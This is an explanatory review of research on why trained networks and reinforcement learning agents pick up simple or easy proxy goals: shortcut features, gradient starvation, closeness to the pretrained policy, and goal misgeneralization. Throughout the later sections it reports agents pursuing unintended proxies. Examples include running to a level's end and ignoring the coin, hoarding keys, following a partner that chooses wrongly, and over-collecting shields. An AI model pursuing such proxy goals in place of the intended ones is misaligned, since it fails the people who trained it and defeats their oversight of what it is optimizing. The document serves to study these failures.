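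In a second version, each picture also contained a watermark, a pattern of pixels along the right edge. The watermarks helped to predict the label but came from a large collection, so a network had to memorize many of them to benefit. With moderate amounts of data, the bias towards simplicity led the networks to rely on the digit's shape, as the experimenters wanted, but with more data of the same kind they switched to the watermarks.

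The experimenters measured each feature's description length by training a network on that feature alone and adding up its excess errors until it had learned the feature. As with online coding, this measure counts a feature as simple if a network learns it quickly. The close match supports the trade-off between a feature's description length and its accuracy, but we would also expect it if speed of learning mattered instead of description length.

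### What the network learns first

A commenter on the 2022 forum post that offered the volume intuition for goals suggested considering "kinetics rather than energetics". In chemistry, a reaction can end in the product that forms fastest even though another would be more stable. By analogy, a network may end up with the function it reaches first, regardless of that function's share of parameter space. The commenter asked what determines the relative gradients towards different rules of thumb when training starts from small random parameters.

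There is good evidence that networks learn simple functions first. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) summarizes several studies of this, including one in which networks learned slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a finding that a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs, can explain a nonlinear network's predictions early in training. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) surveys earlier work and reports that transformers typically learn interactions among a few inputs before interactions among many.

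What a network learns first matters because it may not go on to learn the rest. Gradient starvation is one reason this can happen. Suppose every piece of cheese in the training pictures is both yellow and wedge-shaped, and no other object is either. With the usual error measure, each example pushes the parameters in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. At the start, p is about 0.5. Once the network has learned to use colour, p might be 0.99, so the push shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01. The signal for learning shape is then fifty times weaker, although shape predicts the label just as well as before.

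*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with two classes of points on a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that depends on both horizontal and vertical position. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line does separate the classes, the network learns to use horizontal position alone. Longer training didn't change this, and neither did several standard methods of preventing overfitting, a different optimizer or a different architecture.

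The feature a network learns first need not be the simpler one. The term *gradient starvation* first appeared in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analyses an input with two features, one present in every example of a class and the other only in some. The frequent feature starves the rare one of gradient, even though the frequent feature is no simpler. Langosco and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their key-hoarding agent, which collected keys more often than it opened chests.

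The two accounts predict different results when designers change the order of the training data. If training amounts to a draw from all the functions that fit, only the complete set of examples matters, so showing the network wedge-shaped cheese of every colour for the first week should not change the outcome. On the order-of-learning account, it could matter a great deal, because the network would already rely on shape when colour became informative. Both accounts can be partly right, since SGD may well reach a function quickly if that function occupies a large region.

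### Experiments with shortcuts

To measure how strong the bias is, experimenters build data in which two or more features predict the label, then break the link between one feature and the label and see whether accuracy falls. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran experiments of this kind in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes perfectly using that feature. A "linear" feature needs one piece, with one class on each side, while a "5-slab" feature needs four because the classes alternate in five bands.

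One dataset had 50 features, one linear and 49 more complex (called 5-slabs), each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. The experimenters trained several kinds of network, then shuffled the values of chosen features across the test examples. Shuffling the linear feature cut the networks' score from a perfect 1.0 to 0.5, which is no better than chance. Shuffling all 49 of the others left the score at 1.0. In a larger version, a network relied on a single simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy using the complex features, so those were not too hard to learn.

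The result was the same with images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 on top of a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 on top of a photograph of a truck, and trained four large image classifiers to tell the two combinations apart. All four relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photographs had no effect on their answers. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

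In these cases the simple feature was perfectly accurate, so training didn't penalize relying on it. A further experiment therefore used a noisy linear feature, which predicted the label only 95% of the time, alongside 7-slab features that were always right. The networks still relied only on the linear feature, and their test accuracy was about 95%. Their training accuracy was 98% to 99.9%, which suggests that they memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning a complex feature that would have covered them all.

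This result is hard to explain by description length in an ordinary programming language. A program for a 7-slab rule needs five more cuts than one for the linear rule, which might add a few dozen bits. The linear feature doesn't predict the label for a tenth of the examples, and memorizing those labels takes about 1,000 bits for every 10,000 examples in the dataset. The slab rule therefore becomes the shorter description even on a fairly small dataset. Slabs may take far more bits in the network's own description language, but gradient starvation is a more direct explanation. Once the network has learned the linear feature, only about a tenth of the examples still contribute much gradient towards learning the slab features. Shah and colleagues searched over four training settings without finding any that helped, though they note that this doesn't rule out that some version of SGD could.

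Proofs in small cases also support both accounts. For a dataset with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many irrelevant ones, Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer soon puts almost all its weight on the linear feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition. They set out to supply one and to establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

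Hermann and colleagues separated a feature's complexity from its availability in experiments with amplified shortcuts. In their main dataset, the core feature and the shortcut were equally simple, since the best rule for each was a single straight cut, and they differed only in signal strength. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would have relied somewhat on the shortcut, so the experimenters subtracted the ideal classifier's reliance from the network's. This gave a shortcut bias between −1 and 1, and one trained network scored 0.53.

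Networks over-relied on the shortcut when its signal was 64 times as strong as the core feature's, even though the shortcut was only 85% accurate, and deeper networks showed a stronger bias. In the pictures of a circle and a square, making the circle four times as large was enough to produce the bias. Description length can't explain why the networks neglected the core feature, since a program for either rule would be about the same length.

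The order-of-learning account explains this easily, because a stronger signal produces larger gradients. The volume account may explain it too. The output of a network with random parameters changes more in response to its stronger inputs, so random networks probably depend on those inputs more often. If so, the functions that fill most of parameter space are not always the ones with the shortest programs. The mouse could then learn to pursue a large, bright confounding object instead of the cheese, even if that goal is no simpler.

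An experimenter who looks only at what a network learns first may overlook a confounding feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* applies its measure of availability to pictures of land birds and water birds, in which the background is a well-known shortcut. As expected, a shortcut that the network learned faster than the correct label scored as more available. However, the measure did not detect a second shortcut that the network began to use later in training.

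### How much depends on the network

A serious objection to premise 2 is that the bias comes from particular design choices and isn't a general property of neural networks. The experiments with tanh show that changing the initial parameters can weaken it. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a 2024 result that the choice of activation function can strengthen or weaken the bias, and adds that other aspects of the architecture can matter. Its experimenters search for an activation function that gives a network a better inductive bias for the task, instead of accepting a standard one. If a designer can do that, a network's preference for simple functions is the result of a design choice, which someone may have made without knowing its effect.

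Hermann and colleagues also found that linear networks were close to unbiased in how they weighed signal strength against accuracy, but that adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce a shortcut bias. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this bias is absent from linear networks and present in two-layer networks with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero.

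The networks people use in practice tend to favour simple functions. Mingard and colleagues found that changing the spread of a ReLU network's initial parameters barely affected this bias. Shah and colleagues found the same extreme reliance on simple features in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and with different activation functions, optimizers and regularization methods. For each kind of network, they also computed a single small change that, when applied to every input, would make the network misclassify most examples. The changes were nearly the same for all three kinds, which suggests that the same feature is simple for each of them, at least when the difference is as large as that between a feature that separates the classes with one cut and one that needs four.

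This reply seems right that the bias exists, but a designer can't use it to predict how strong the bias will be, or how a given network will rank two features of similar complexity. A strong bias also isn't always useful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment in which Teney and colleagues trained networks with different strengths of simplicity bias and found that encouraging simplicity improved results on images. It then argues that the effect differs between types of image task.

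Earlier training can also change the ranking. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* suggests that a network trained on varied data already encodes part of the description of complex features, so it should need fewer new examples before it starts to use them. The digit experiments did not test this because their networks started from random parameters. If so, a pretrained network could need fewer disambiguating mazes than a new one to learn to seek the cheese, even with the same architecture and training data.

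## Whether the bias carries over to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised learning, the agent's actions determine the data it learns from, and a goal it never reaches never earns a reward. Training therefore favours goals that are easy to reach, whether or not they have short descriptions. For the same reasons, the outcome depends more on the agent's initial policy.

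### How acting changes the training data

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) isolates the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning in a small example where one action is correct in each situation. If the agent chooses that action with probability u, the strength of the training signal in supervised learning is proportional to 1 − u, as in gradient starvation. In basic reinforcement learning it is proportional to u(1 − u), because the agent learns only from rewarded actions it happens to take. When u = 0.01, the supervised signal is 0.99 and the reinforcement signal is 0.0099, a hundred times weaker.

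The problem is worse when rewards are sparse, meaning that most attempts earn nothing. A mouse that stumbles on the cheese once in 10,000 attempts will need about that many to earn its first reward. Exploration, which means trying actions that seem poor under the current policy, can shorten the wait, but random exploration finds nearby goals before remote ones. Discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards, also favours nearby goals.

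The starting policy matters for a similar reason. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) points out that the standard policy gradient can be very slow to raise the probability of an action that starts out unlikely. This is a problem when the payoffs change after an agent has settled on one course of action.

When several tasks share parameters, progress on one can also undo progress on another. Schaul's group calculated that, with two tasks, an agent that is initially poor at both has a better than even chance of starting in a region where only one improves. Such an agent masters that task, then reaches a long plateau before it learns the other. The plateaus disappeared when the group gave each task its own network or trained the shared network with supervised learning.

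These effects add to any simplicity bias in the network itself, which is harder to measure in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. *SimBa* (2024) notes that the data keep changing during training, which makes it difficult to compare architectures by the functions they learn. It therefore scores an architecture before training, by averaging 1/c over random initial parameters, where c is the complexity of the function the network computes. The score relies on earlier findings, including those of Valle Pérez and colleagues, that initial complexity predicts complexity after training. It can rank architectures, but it does not directly show which goal a trained policy will pursue.

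### When one rewarded goal is easier to achieve

Take a mouse with an either-or reward, which earns 1 for reaching either the bell (goal A) or the cheese (goal B). At the start of each episode it goes for the bell with probability p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and otherwise for the cheese. Training adjusts the parameter θ. If the mouse succeeds with probability q_A when it tries for the bell and q_B when it tries for the cheese, its expected reward is

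J(θ) = p·q_A + (1 − p)·q_B.

Since dp/dθ = p(1 − p), the gradient is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(q_A − q_B).

Suppose the mouse reaches the bell in 90% of its attempts and the cheese in 30%, and at first tries for each equally often. The gradient is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. It stays positive as p grows, so training keeps making the mouse more likely to go for the bell. The goals differ in the formula only in their success rates, so this would happen even if "reach the bell" had a much longer description than "reach the cheese".

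How far the mouse drifts depends on how long it trains. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs about 1,800 average updates to go from trying for the bell half the time to 99% of the time. If its success rates were 90% and 84%, it would need about 18,000, so a short experiment could miss the effect of a small difference in ease.

Multiplying each success rate by γ^T, where T is the number of steps to the goal, accounts for distance. If the mouse succeeds 90% of the time at both goals, but the bell is 10 steps away and the cheese is 40, the gradient at p = 0.5 with γ = 0.99 is about 0.05 in favour of the bell.

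The formula treats the success rates as fixed, but practice improves them. Let φ be the mouse's skill at reaching the cheese, with q_B = σ(φ). The gradient for φ is (1 − p)·q_B·(1 − q_B), so at a given skill level the mouse improves in proportion to how often it tries for the cheese. With q_B = 0.3, the gradient is 0.105 when p = 0.5 and 0.021 when p = 0.9, so a mouse that has drifted this far towards the bell improves at reaching the cheese a fifth as fast. How easy each goal is early in training therefore matters most, even if practice would eventually have made the cheese as easy to reach as the bell.

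Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a version with any number of fixed behaviours. Behaviour i has weight w_i, which is the probability of using it, and average reward r_i. Each weight depends on a parameter η_i, which changes during training at the rate

dη_i/dt = w_i(r_i − R̄),

where R̄ is the current average reward over all behaviours. For two goals this gives the same p(1 − p)(q_A − q_B) as before. They prove that, with enough training, the weight of every behaviour with less than the highest reward shrinks to zero.

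Imitation learning has no such drift. If the expert goes for the bell in a fraction a of episodes, the gradient of the usual imitation objective with respect to θ is a − p, so the mouse ends up copying the expert's proportions, whichever goal is easier to reach.

### When the goals coincide

In the original maze, the cheese is always in the top-right corner, so a mouse that reaches the cheese also reaches the corner. The two goals therefore have equal success rates, so q_A − q_B = 0 and the gradient above is zero for every p. Which goal the agent pursues then depends on which features the network uses to choose its moves and on any initial advantage that its starting parameters give one of the goals.

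A small model shows how features can decide even though the reward doesn't distinguish the goals. At each junction, the mouse receives a signal of strength s₁ pointing towards the cheese and another of strength s₂ pointing towards the corner. During training both point the same way, and the mouse turns that way with probability q = σ(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂). If every correct turn earns a reward of 1, the gradients are

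dJ/dw₁ = q(1 − q)s₁ and dJ/dw₂ = q(1 − q)s₂.

Suppose the corner's signal is twice as strong as the cheese's. If both weights start at zero, the corner's weight, w₂, grows twice as fast as the cheese's weight, w₁. When the designers later move the cheese so that the signals point in opposite directions, the corner's signal is twice as strong and has twice the weight, so it affects the mouse's choice four times as much. This policy shows the same availability effect that Hermann and colleagues found in classifiers.

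An agent can therefore choose the easier goal for two different reasons. With an either-or reward, the mouse may prefer the bell because it reaches the bell more often or sooner. When the goals coincide, it may go to the corner because the corner is easier to detect. An experimenter can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If the mouse no longer prefers the bell after training in mazes where both goals take equally long to reach and attempts succeed equally often, it preferred the bell because the bell was easier to reach. If a larger, brighter cheese during training makes the mouse go to the cheese in the test, visibility mattered. The two causes can also oppose each other, as when one goal is close but hard to see.

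Only the effect of features bears on premise 2 of the easier-goal argument, because ease of execution works through the reward itself.

### Is there a reason to want simple policies?

Occam's razor has a clear rationale in prediction. Probabilities must add up to one, so a predictor that gives more to one hypothesis must give less to others, and only a limited number of hypotheses can have short codes. The researcher Abram Demski asked whether a similar principle, which he called "instrumental Occam", applies to action. Expected utility has no such constraint, since learning that one plan is better than expected doesn't make the others worse. For an ideal decision-maker, a huge table of what to do in each situation is as good as a simple rule that recommends the same actions.

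Respondents offered several reasons to expect or want simple policies anyway. One respondent considered an agent that samples a hypothesis about its environment, favouring simple ones, and then follows the best policy for that hypothesis. "Find the best policy for this hypothesis" is a program of fixed length, so the policy is at most a constant number of bits longer than the hypothesis. This doesn't account for computing time, which may make the best policy impossible to find in practice.

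Another argument for preferring short policies is that an agent that learns by trial and error has only a rough estimate of how good each policy is, and may pick one that was merely lucky. Suppose 1,000 policies each succeed half the time, and the agent tries each one in ten mazes. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 62%. If the agent considers only ten policies, the chance is about 1%. There are fewer short policies than long ones, so a preference for short ones reduces the risk of picking a lucky one.

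A third respondent proposed treating one's own actions as unknown quantities in a model of the world and asking which actions are most probable given that things turn out well. Choosing an action then becomes a kind of prediction, so Occam's razor applies as it does to other predictions. Demski was unconvinced, because a bias towards simple policies then looks like an unexplained assumption of the method.

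The main objection came from machine-learning practice. In supervised learning, designers often push a network towards simpler functions with techniques such as penalties on large parameters. Several leading reinforcement learning algorithms instead give the policy an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping its actions varied. Reinforcement learning also uses such penalties, but mostly on networks that predict something, such as how much reward an action will bring. The objector concluded that an agent needs a simple rule for predicting reward from its actions, but has less need for a simple rule for choosing them. He made an exception for agents that must be predictable to others.

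The entropy bonus is weaker evidence than it seems. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) describes it as encouraging the agent to stay close to a simple policy that chooses every action equally often. A policy can choose actions at random and still have a very short description.

The argument from noise may also support most of the objection, because estimating how well a policy will do is itself a prediction. Both sides could then agree that simplicity helps wherever an agent has to generalize from limited experience. But the easier-goal argument depends on training producing simple policies, and this agreement wouldn't settle whether it does. A policy network's architecture can bias it towards simple functions even if its designers have no reason to want that. Even if much of the bias is in the predictive parts, it could still affect goals. An agent that learns to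 predict reward from mazes with cheese in the corner might learn that corners contain reward, and then plan to reach them.

### Imposing simplicity on purpose

Some designers have built in a preference for simple policies. Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Description Length Control*, give an agent two policies. The control policy chooses the actions, and training rewards it for success but penalizes it for departing from a default policy. The default policy learns to reproduce what successful control policies do across many tasks, at the lowest total cost

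L(D | H) + L(H).

Here H is the default policy, L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe it, and L(D | H) is the number needed to correct its errors about the successful behaviour D. The method approximates L(H) with a penalty that removes unnecessary parameters from the default policy.

They tested this in a grid world of four rooms connected by doors. In the first phase, the goal appeared in two of the rooms and the agent had 100 steps per episode. In the second, the goal appeared in the other two rooms and the agent had 25 steps. With a simplicity penalty, the default policy learned to ignore the input that shows where the goal is because, averaged over many goals, the agent's position and last move better predicted its next action, which was usually to head for the nearest door. This agent adapted quickly to the new rooms. An agent whose default policy had no simplicity penalty kept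 using the goal input and overfitted to the old goals.

In another test, the goal input first marked the rewarded location and later the unrewarded one, and the agent with the simple default policy again adapted faster. When a simulated robot had to stand, walk or run, the default policy dropped several velocity measurements and the input naming the task.

These results are relevant to premise 3, the step from simple functions to simple goals. The shortest policy that roughly fits many tasks had no goal, only habits such as going to the door. The agent still reached its goals because the control policy kept the goal input. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) uses the same division to model human thinking, with a more powerful process taking over when a simple habit would choose wrongly. If designers put strong pressure for simplicity on an agent's only policy, that policy may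 follow its instructions less closely.

### Staying close to the starting policy

Agents that start from a pretrained model may be subject to another bias. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning prefers, among all policies that solve a new task, those closest to the policy it started from. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

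KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of output y before and after training. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the new policy often does things that the old one almost never did.

The experiments used a language model with three billion parameters, trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model, trained to pick up a can. Some models learned by reinforcement, with a reward for success and no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. Others learned by supervised fine-tuning, copying answers from another source. As they improved at the new task, the reinforcement-trained models kept nearly all their earlier skills, while the fine-tuned ones lost much of theirs.

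To find out why, they built a small example with pictures of digits, in which any even digit is a correct answer to a picture of an even digit, so many different policies are perfect. The KL divergence between the original and new policies, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this example and 71% in the language models. When they calculated the perfect set of answers closest to the original policy and used it for supervised fine-tuning, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on how close the new policy stays to the original than on the type of training.

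A further comparison showed that the closeness came from the model learning from its own outputs, which are by definition things it was already fairly likely to do. A model trained only on its own correct answers behaved much like one trained with full reinforcement learning, while a model trained on other sources' correct and incorrect answers behaved like one trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

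Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1 and under certain conditions, policy gradient training converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀). For example, suppose a pretrained mouse goes to the corner 60% of the time, goes to the cheese 20%, and wanders 20%, and the designers reward reaching either the corner or the cheese. The closest fully successful policy never wanders and keeps the 3 to 1 ratio of corner to cheese, so the mouse goes to the corner 75% of the time and to the cheese 25%.

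The proof assumes a convex set of possible policies, which a neural network generally doesn't provide. Barzdukas and colleagues analyse an equation that gives a different answer. They prove that if two behaviours earn the same highest reward and some other behaviour earns less, the more common of the two increases its lead. Applied to this mouse, their equation gives about 90% for the corner and 9% for the cheese by the time wandering has fallen to 1%. The corner stays ahead on either calculation, but on this one its initial lead of 3 to 1 grows to about 10 to 1, even though the corner and the cheese earn the same reward.

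### Does closeness replace simplicity?

Closeness to the starting policy and ease are partly the same thing. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives the smallest KL divergence needed to raise the success rate from z to α. For complete success (α = 1), this is log(1/z), so a goal that the pretrained policy already achieves half the time is one bit away, and one that it achieves once in 1,024 attempts is ten bits away. These bits resemble a description length in a language that has short codes for what the starting policy already tends to do. A goal that sounds complicated in English could therefore be simple for a pretrained agent if pretraining made it familiar.

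Reward can still shift a model away from the format it initially uses most. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small language models on mathematical solutions in several formats, then rewarded them for correct answers. One model began by writing 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, but it soon used the second, more accurate format almost exclusively. When the experimenters doubled the amount of pretraining data in the first format, the model settled on that format instead, although it was less accurate at the start and overall accuracy fell. Models with 150 million parameters tended to settle on the simpler, code-like format, and models with a billion parameters on ordinary language. These formats are ways of answering rather than goals, but the results show that neither a format's initial frequency nor its initial success rate always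 predicts which one a model will settle on.

Explicitly penalizing a policy for moving away from its starting point doesn't guarantee that its original preferences survive. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that if the reward gap between the best strategy and the next is large enough relative to the penalty's strength β, the best possible policy uses one strategy almost all the time. With a standard KL penalty, a reward gap of Δ multiplies the odds of the higher-reward strategy against the other by e^(Δ/β). If an easy goal starts with odds of 1 to 99 and earns 0.6 more reward, its odds become about 4 to 1 at β = 0.1 and more than 1,600 to 1 at β = 0.05.

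Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning can add to the starting policy. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that it mostly increases the frequency of behaviour the pretrained model already produces occasionally. In support, it cites a finding that pretrained models often catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions if they get enough attempts at each problem. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a counterexample. Its models learned to combine several basic steps into one, a strategy that was not fully formed before reinforcement learning, but only if pretraining had taught them to organize the basic steps suitably. If goals work similarly, a pretrained agent may be able to adopt goals that it does not already pursue.

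The case for closeness is weakest when different goals lead to the same behavior in training. A mouse that seeks the cheese and one that seeks the corner make the same moves in every training maze, so on those mazes they are equally far from the starting policy. A preference for closeness favors neither unless it also applies to mazes outside training.

Some evidence suggests the bias may not carry over. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that process images and text on five recent reasoning tasks in sequence, and found that reinforcement learning still caused severe forgetting. They prove that staying close to the old policy on old tasks limits the loss of performance on those tasks, but staying close on the new task does so only if the old and new inputs are similar. A mouse could therefore stay close to its starting policy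 in every training maze and still behave very differently in mazes where the cheese has moved.

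## Which goal agents pursue after training on a single task

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. Other groups have since repeated and reanalysed these experiments, and some of the results now look like weaker evidence for simplicity bias than they did at first.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Most of the 2022 experiments used games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with randomly generated levels. The agents saw only pixels and usually trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward of 10 for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually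 ignoring the coin.

The agent might have been heading for the wall instead of moving right. To check, the experimenters made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time.

The agent also had a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic had learned to predict reward at the wall. But the policy didn't stop where the critic's estimates were highest, so a bias in the part of an agent that predicts reward need not determine the agent's goal.

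Moving right is probably the shorter policy, and it doesn't require the network to recognize a coin. Langosco and colleagues remark that it appears easier to learn but did not measure this separately.

The experimenters also varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. When this happened in 2% of levels, the agents went for the coin far more often in the test. An agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 2% of its return, so even a small loss was enough to change the outcome. However, 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000. If each of these levels multiplied the odds by 99, like the decisive forks in the cheese maze, together they would outweigh a difference of about 13,000 bits. The preference for moving right is therefore limited, but it could be ten bits or several thousand.

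DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication using a different training algorithm and a network with memory. These agents also ran to the end of the level and scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests they collected coins only by accident. Placing the coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agents collect them throughout the level in the test.

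In the maze experiment, a mouse that had always found its cheese in the top-right corner during training kept going there when Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a square region in that corner, using a larger region for each new agent. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers because the corner no longer predicted the cheese's exact position.

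In a second maze, an agent trained to reach a randomly placed yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. These were also placed at random, so neither was systematically closer. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way. Again, nobody had measured in advance whether colour was easier than shape.

In the last game, only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. On test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

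The suggestion that the agent hoarded keys because collecting them is the denser goal is plausible early in training. An agent can never open more chests than it has found keys, and a clumsy one will pick up keys without reaching a chest. A simpler explanation is that keys were scarce in training and chests were plentiful, so looking for keys was the right priority, and the agent may have carried that priority over to levels where it no longer made sense. This could happen even if keys were no easier to pursue than chests. Varying how often agents find keys, while keeping keys equally scarce relative to chests, would help to separate the two explanations.

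Langosco and colleagues compare such proxies with human motives to explain why they expect them. People care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have, although evolution selected for reproduction. They also cite a 2010 argument that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward if it trains on a proxy. That would favour proxies that give frequent feedback, regardless of how long their descriptions are.

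### Shields, trees and coloured spheres

The DeepMind group added examples in which the agent's own actions change its situation. In the first, an agent moves around a grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield when it collides, it loses no points, and the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields earn nothing by themselves. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

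The group trained some agents in episodes of 25 steps, which were usually too short for them to destroy all the monsters, and tested them for 200 steps. These agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and gathered fewer apples than agents trained in 200-step episodes. Their behaviour was between the intended strategy and always preferring shields. Agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step episodes.

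"Always prefer shields" is a shorter rule than "prefer shields while there are monsters", so the result fits a bias towards short policies. It also fits the scarce-keys explanation, because shields mattered most in nearly every situation the agent had met. *Goal Misgeneralization* points out that the training contained information that distinguished the two goals, since apples earned a reward and shields never did. The experiment didn't separately measure how easy either rule is to learn.

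In the second example, an agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down and never stops learning, so there is no separate test. The grid holds up to ten trees. If n are left, the probability that a new one appears at a given step is

r = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 · log(1 + n) / log 11).

This is about 0.29 with nine trees left, about 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. The agent should therefore leave trees standing when they are scarce.

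At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement earned it more reward. Then it became good enough to chop down all the trees in most copies of the grid, and it earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to spare the last few trees, and both the trees and its reward recovered. When the agent trained in a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, its reward never recovered.

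This is the clearest case of ease of learning, because the DeepMind group tracked how strongly the agent pursued trees throughout training. The agent learned to chop quickly long before it learned restraint. However, the measurement was not independent of the outcome, since both came from the same training runs. An agent also has to be able to chop trees before it can benefit from learning when to stop, so learning to chop quickly was partly a step towards learning restraint.

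In the third example, an agent in a three-dimensional world must visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. When the experimenters replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed that one too. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its observations included the penalties it had just received.

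Following the partner is easier than searching for the right order, since five spheres can be visited in 120 orders. Information about the partner may also have been unusually easy for the network to use, because it was trained partly to predict where the partner was. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, but training some agents without the prediction task could.

### How much adjustment the examples took

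The coloured-spheres agent came from a project on learning by imitation, and nobody designed it to misgeneralize, whereas the two grid worlds were built to show the effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* acknowledges that many of its examples were built for this purpose, so they are little evidence of how often misgeneralization occurs in practice.

One of the researchers later described the work from memory. From the start, the group wanted the monster grid to produce an agent that would keep collecting shields for too long. The first agents ran away from the monsters instead, so the group made the monsters faster. Other agents planned their routes poorly, probably because the objects were too close together. The tree grid began as a never-ending version of the monster grid, but the agents usually failed to learn to collect shields, so the group removed the shields and kept a simpler task.

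The group's first attempt to produce an example with a language model succeeded. They showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten conversations in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression containing them. When the expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for the right number of values. When the expression had none, as in 6 + 2, it still asked a question, such as what 6 was. "Ask at least once" isn't obviously a simpler goal than "ask for what you don't know", so this case is weak evidence for a simplicity bias.

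Other attempts were never published. In one, the group suspected that a model that had summarized news articles would make up facts when summarizing essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but it behaved strangely in many ways and didn't seem to be competently pursuing an unintended goal.

The experimenters chose tasks where they expected agents to learn a particular confounding goal, and adjusted some of the tasks until agents learned it. Counting the published examples therefore won't show how often agents learn the easier goal. The paper notes that its account of goal misgeneralization does not predict which of the possible goals an agent will learn.

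### Colour, shape and luck

Ramanauskas and Şimşek re-examined whether agents choose the yellow gem or the red line in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

They first noticed that objects sometimes disappeared when the game shrank the original images from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 for the agent. The line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. If the two disappear independently, an agent with no preference would choose the gem 65% of the time by going to whichever object it can see and choosing at random when it sees both or neither. That is well short of 89%, but part of the apparent preference for colour could be due to the gem being easier to see.

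The researchers then built a simpler maze, always 5 × 5 and without dead ends, with objects that stayed visible. Training took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents for each experiment, varying only the random seed, which determines the network's initial parameters and the levels it trains on. Competent agents needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent acting at random. Agents heading for one object stepped on the other about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of trials counted as a full preference for it.

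Agents trained to reach a yellow line mostly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green instead of red, many preferred the line. This change is hard to explain if agents simply found colour easier than shape, because neither red nor green matches the yellow they were trained on.

The explanation lies in how computers store images. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow combines red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red numbers or the green ones alone. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green numbers can't see a red line, but a green line looks the same to it as the yellow one did in training. An agent that uses only the red numbers can't see the green line, so it heads for the gem.

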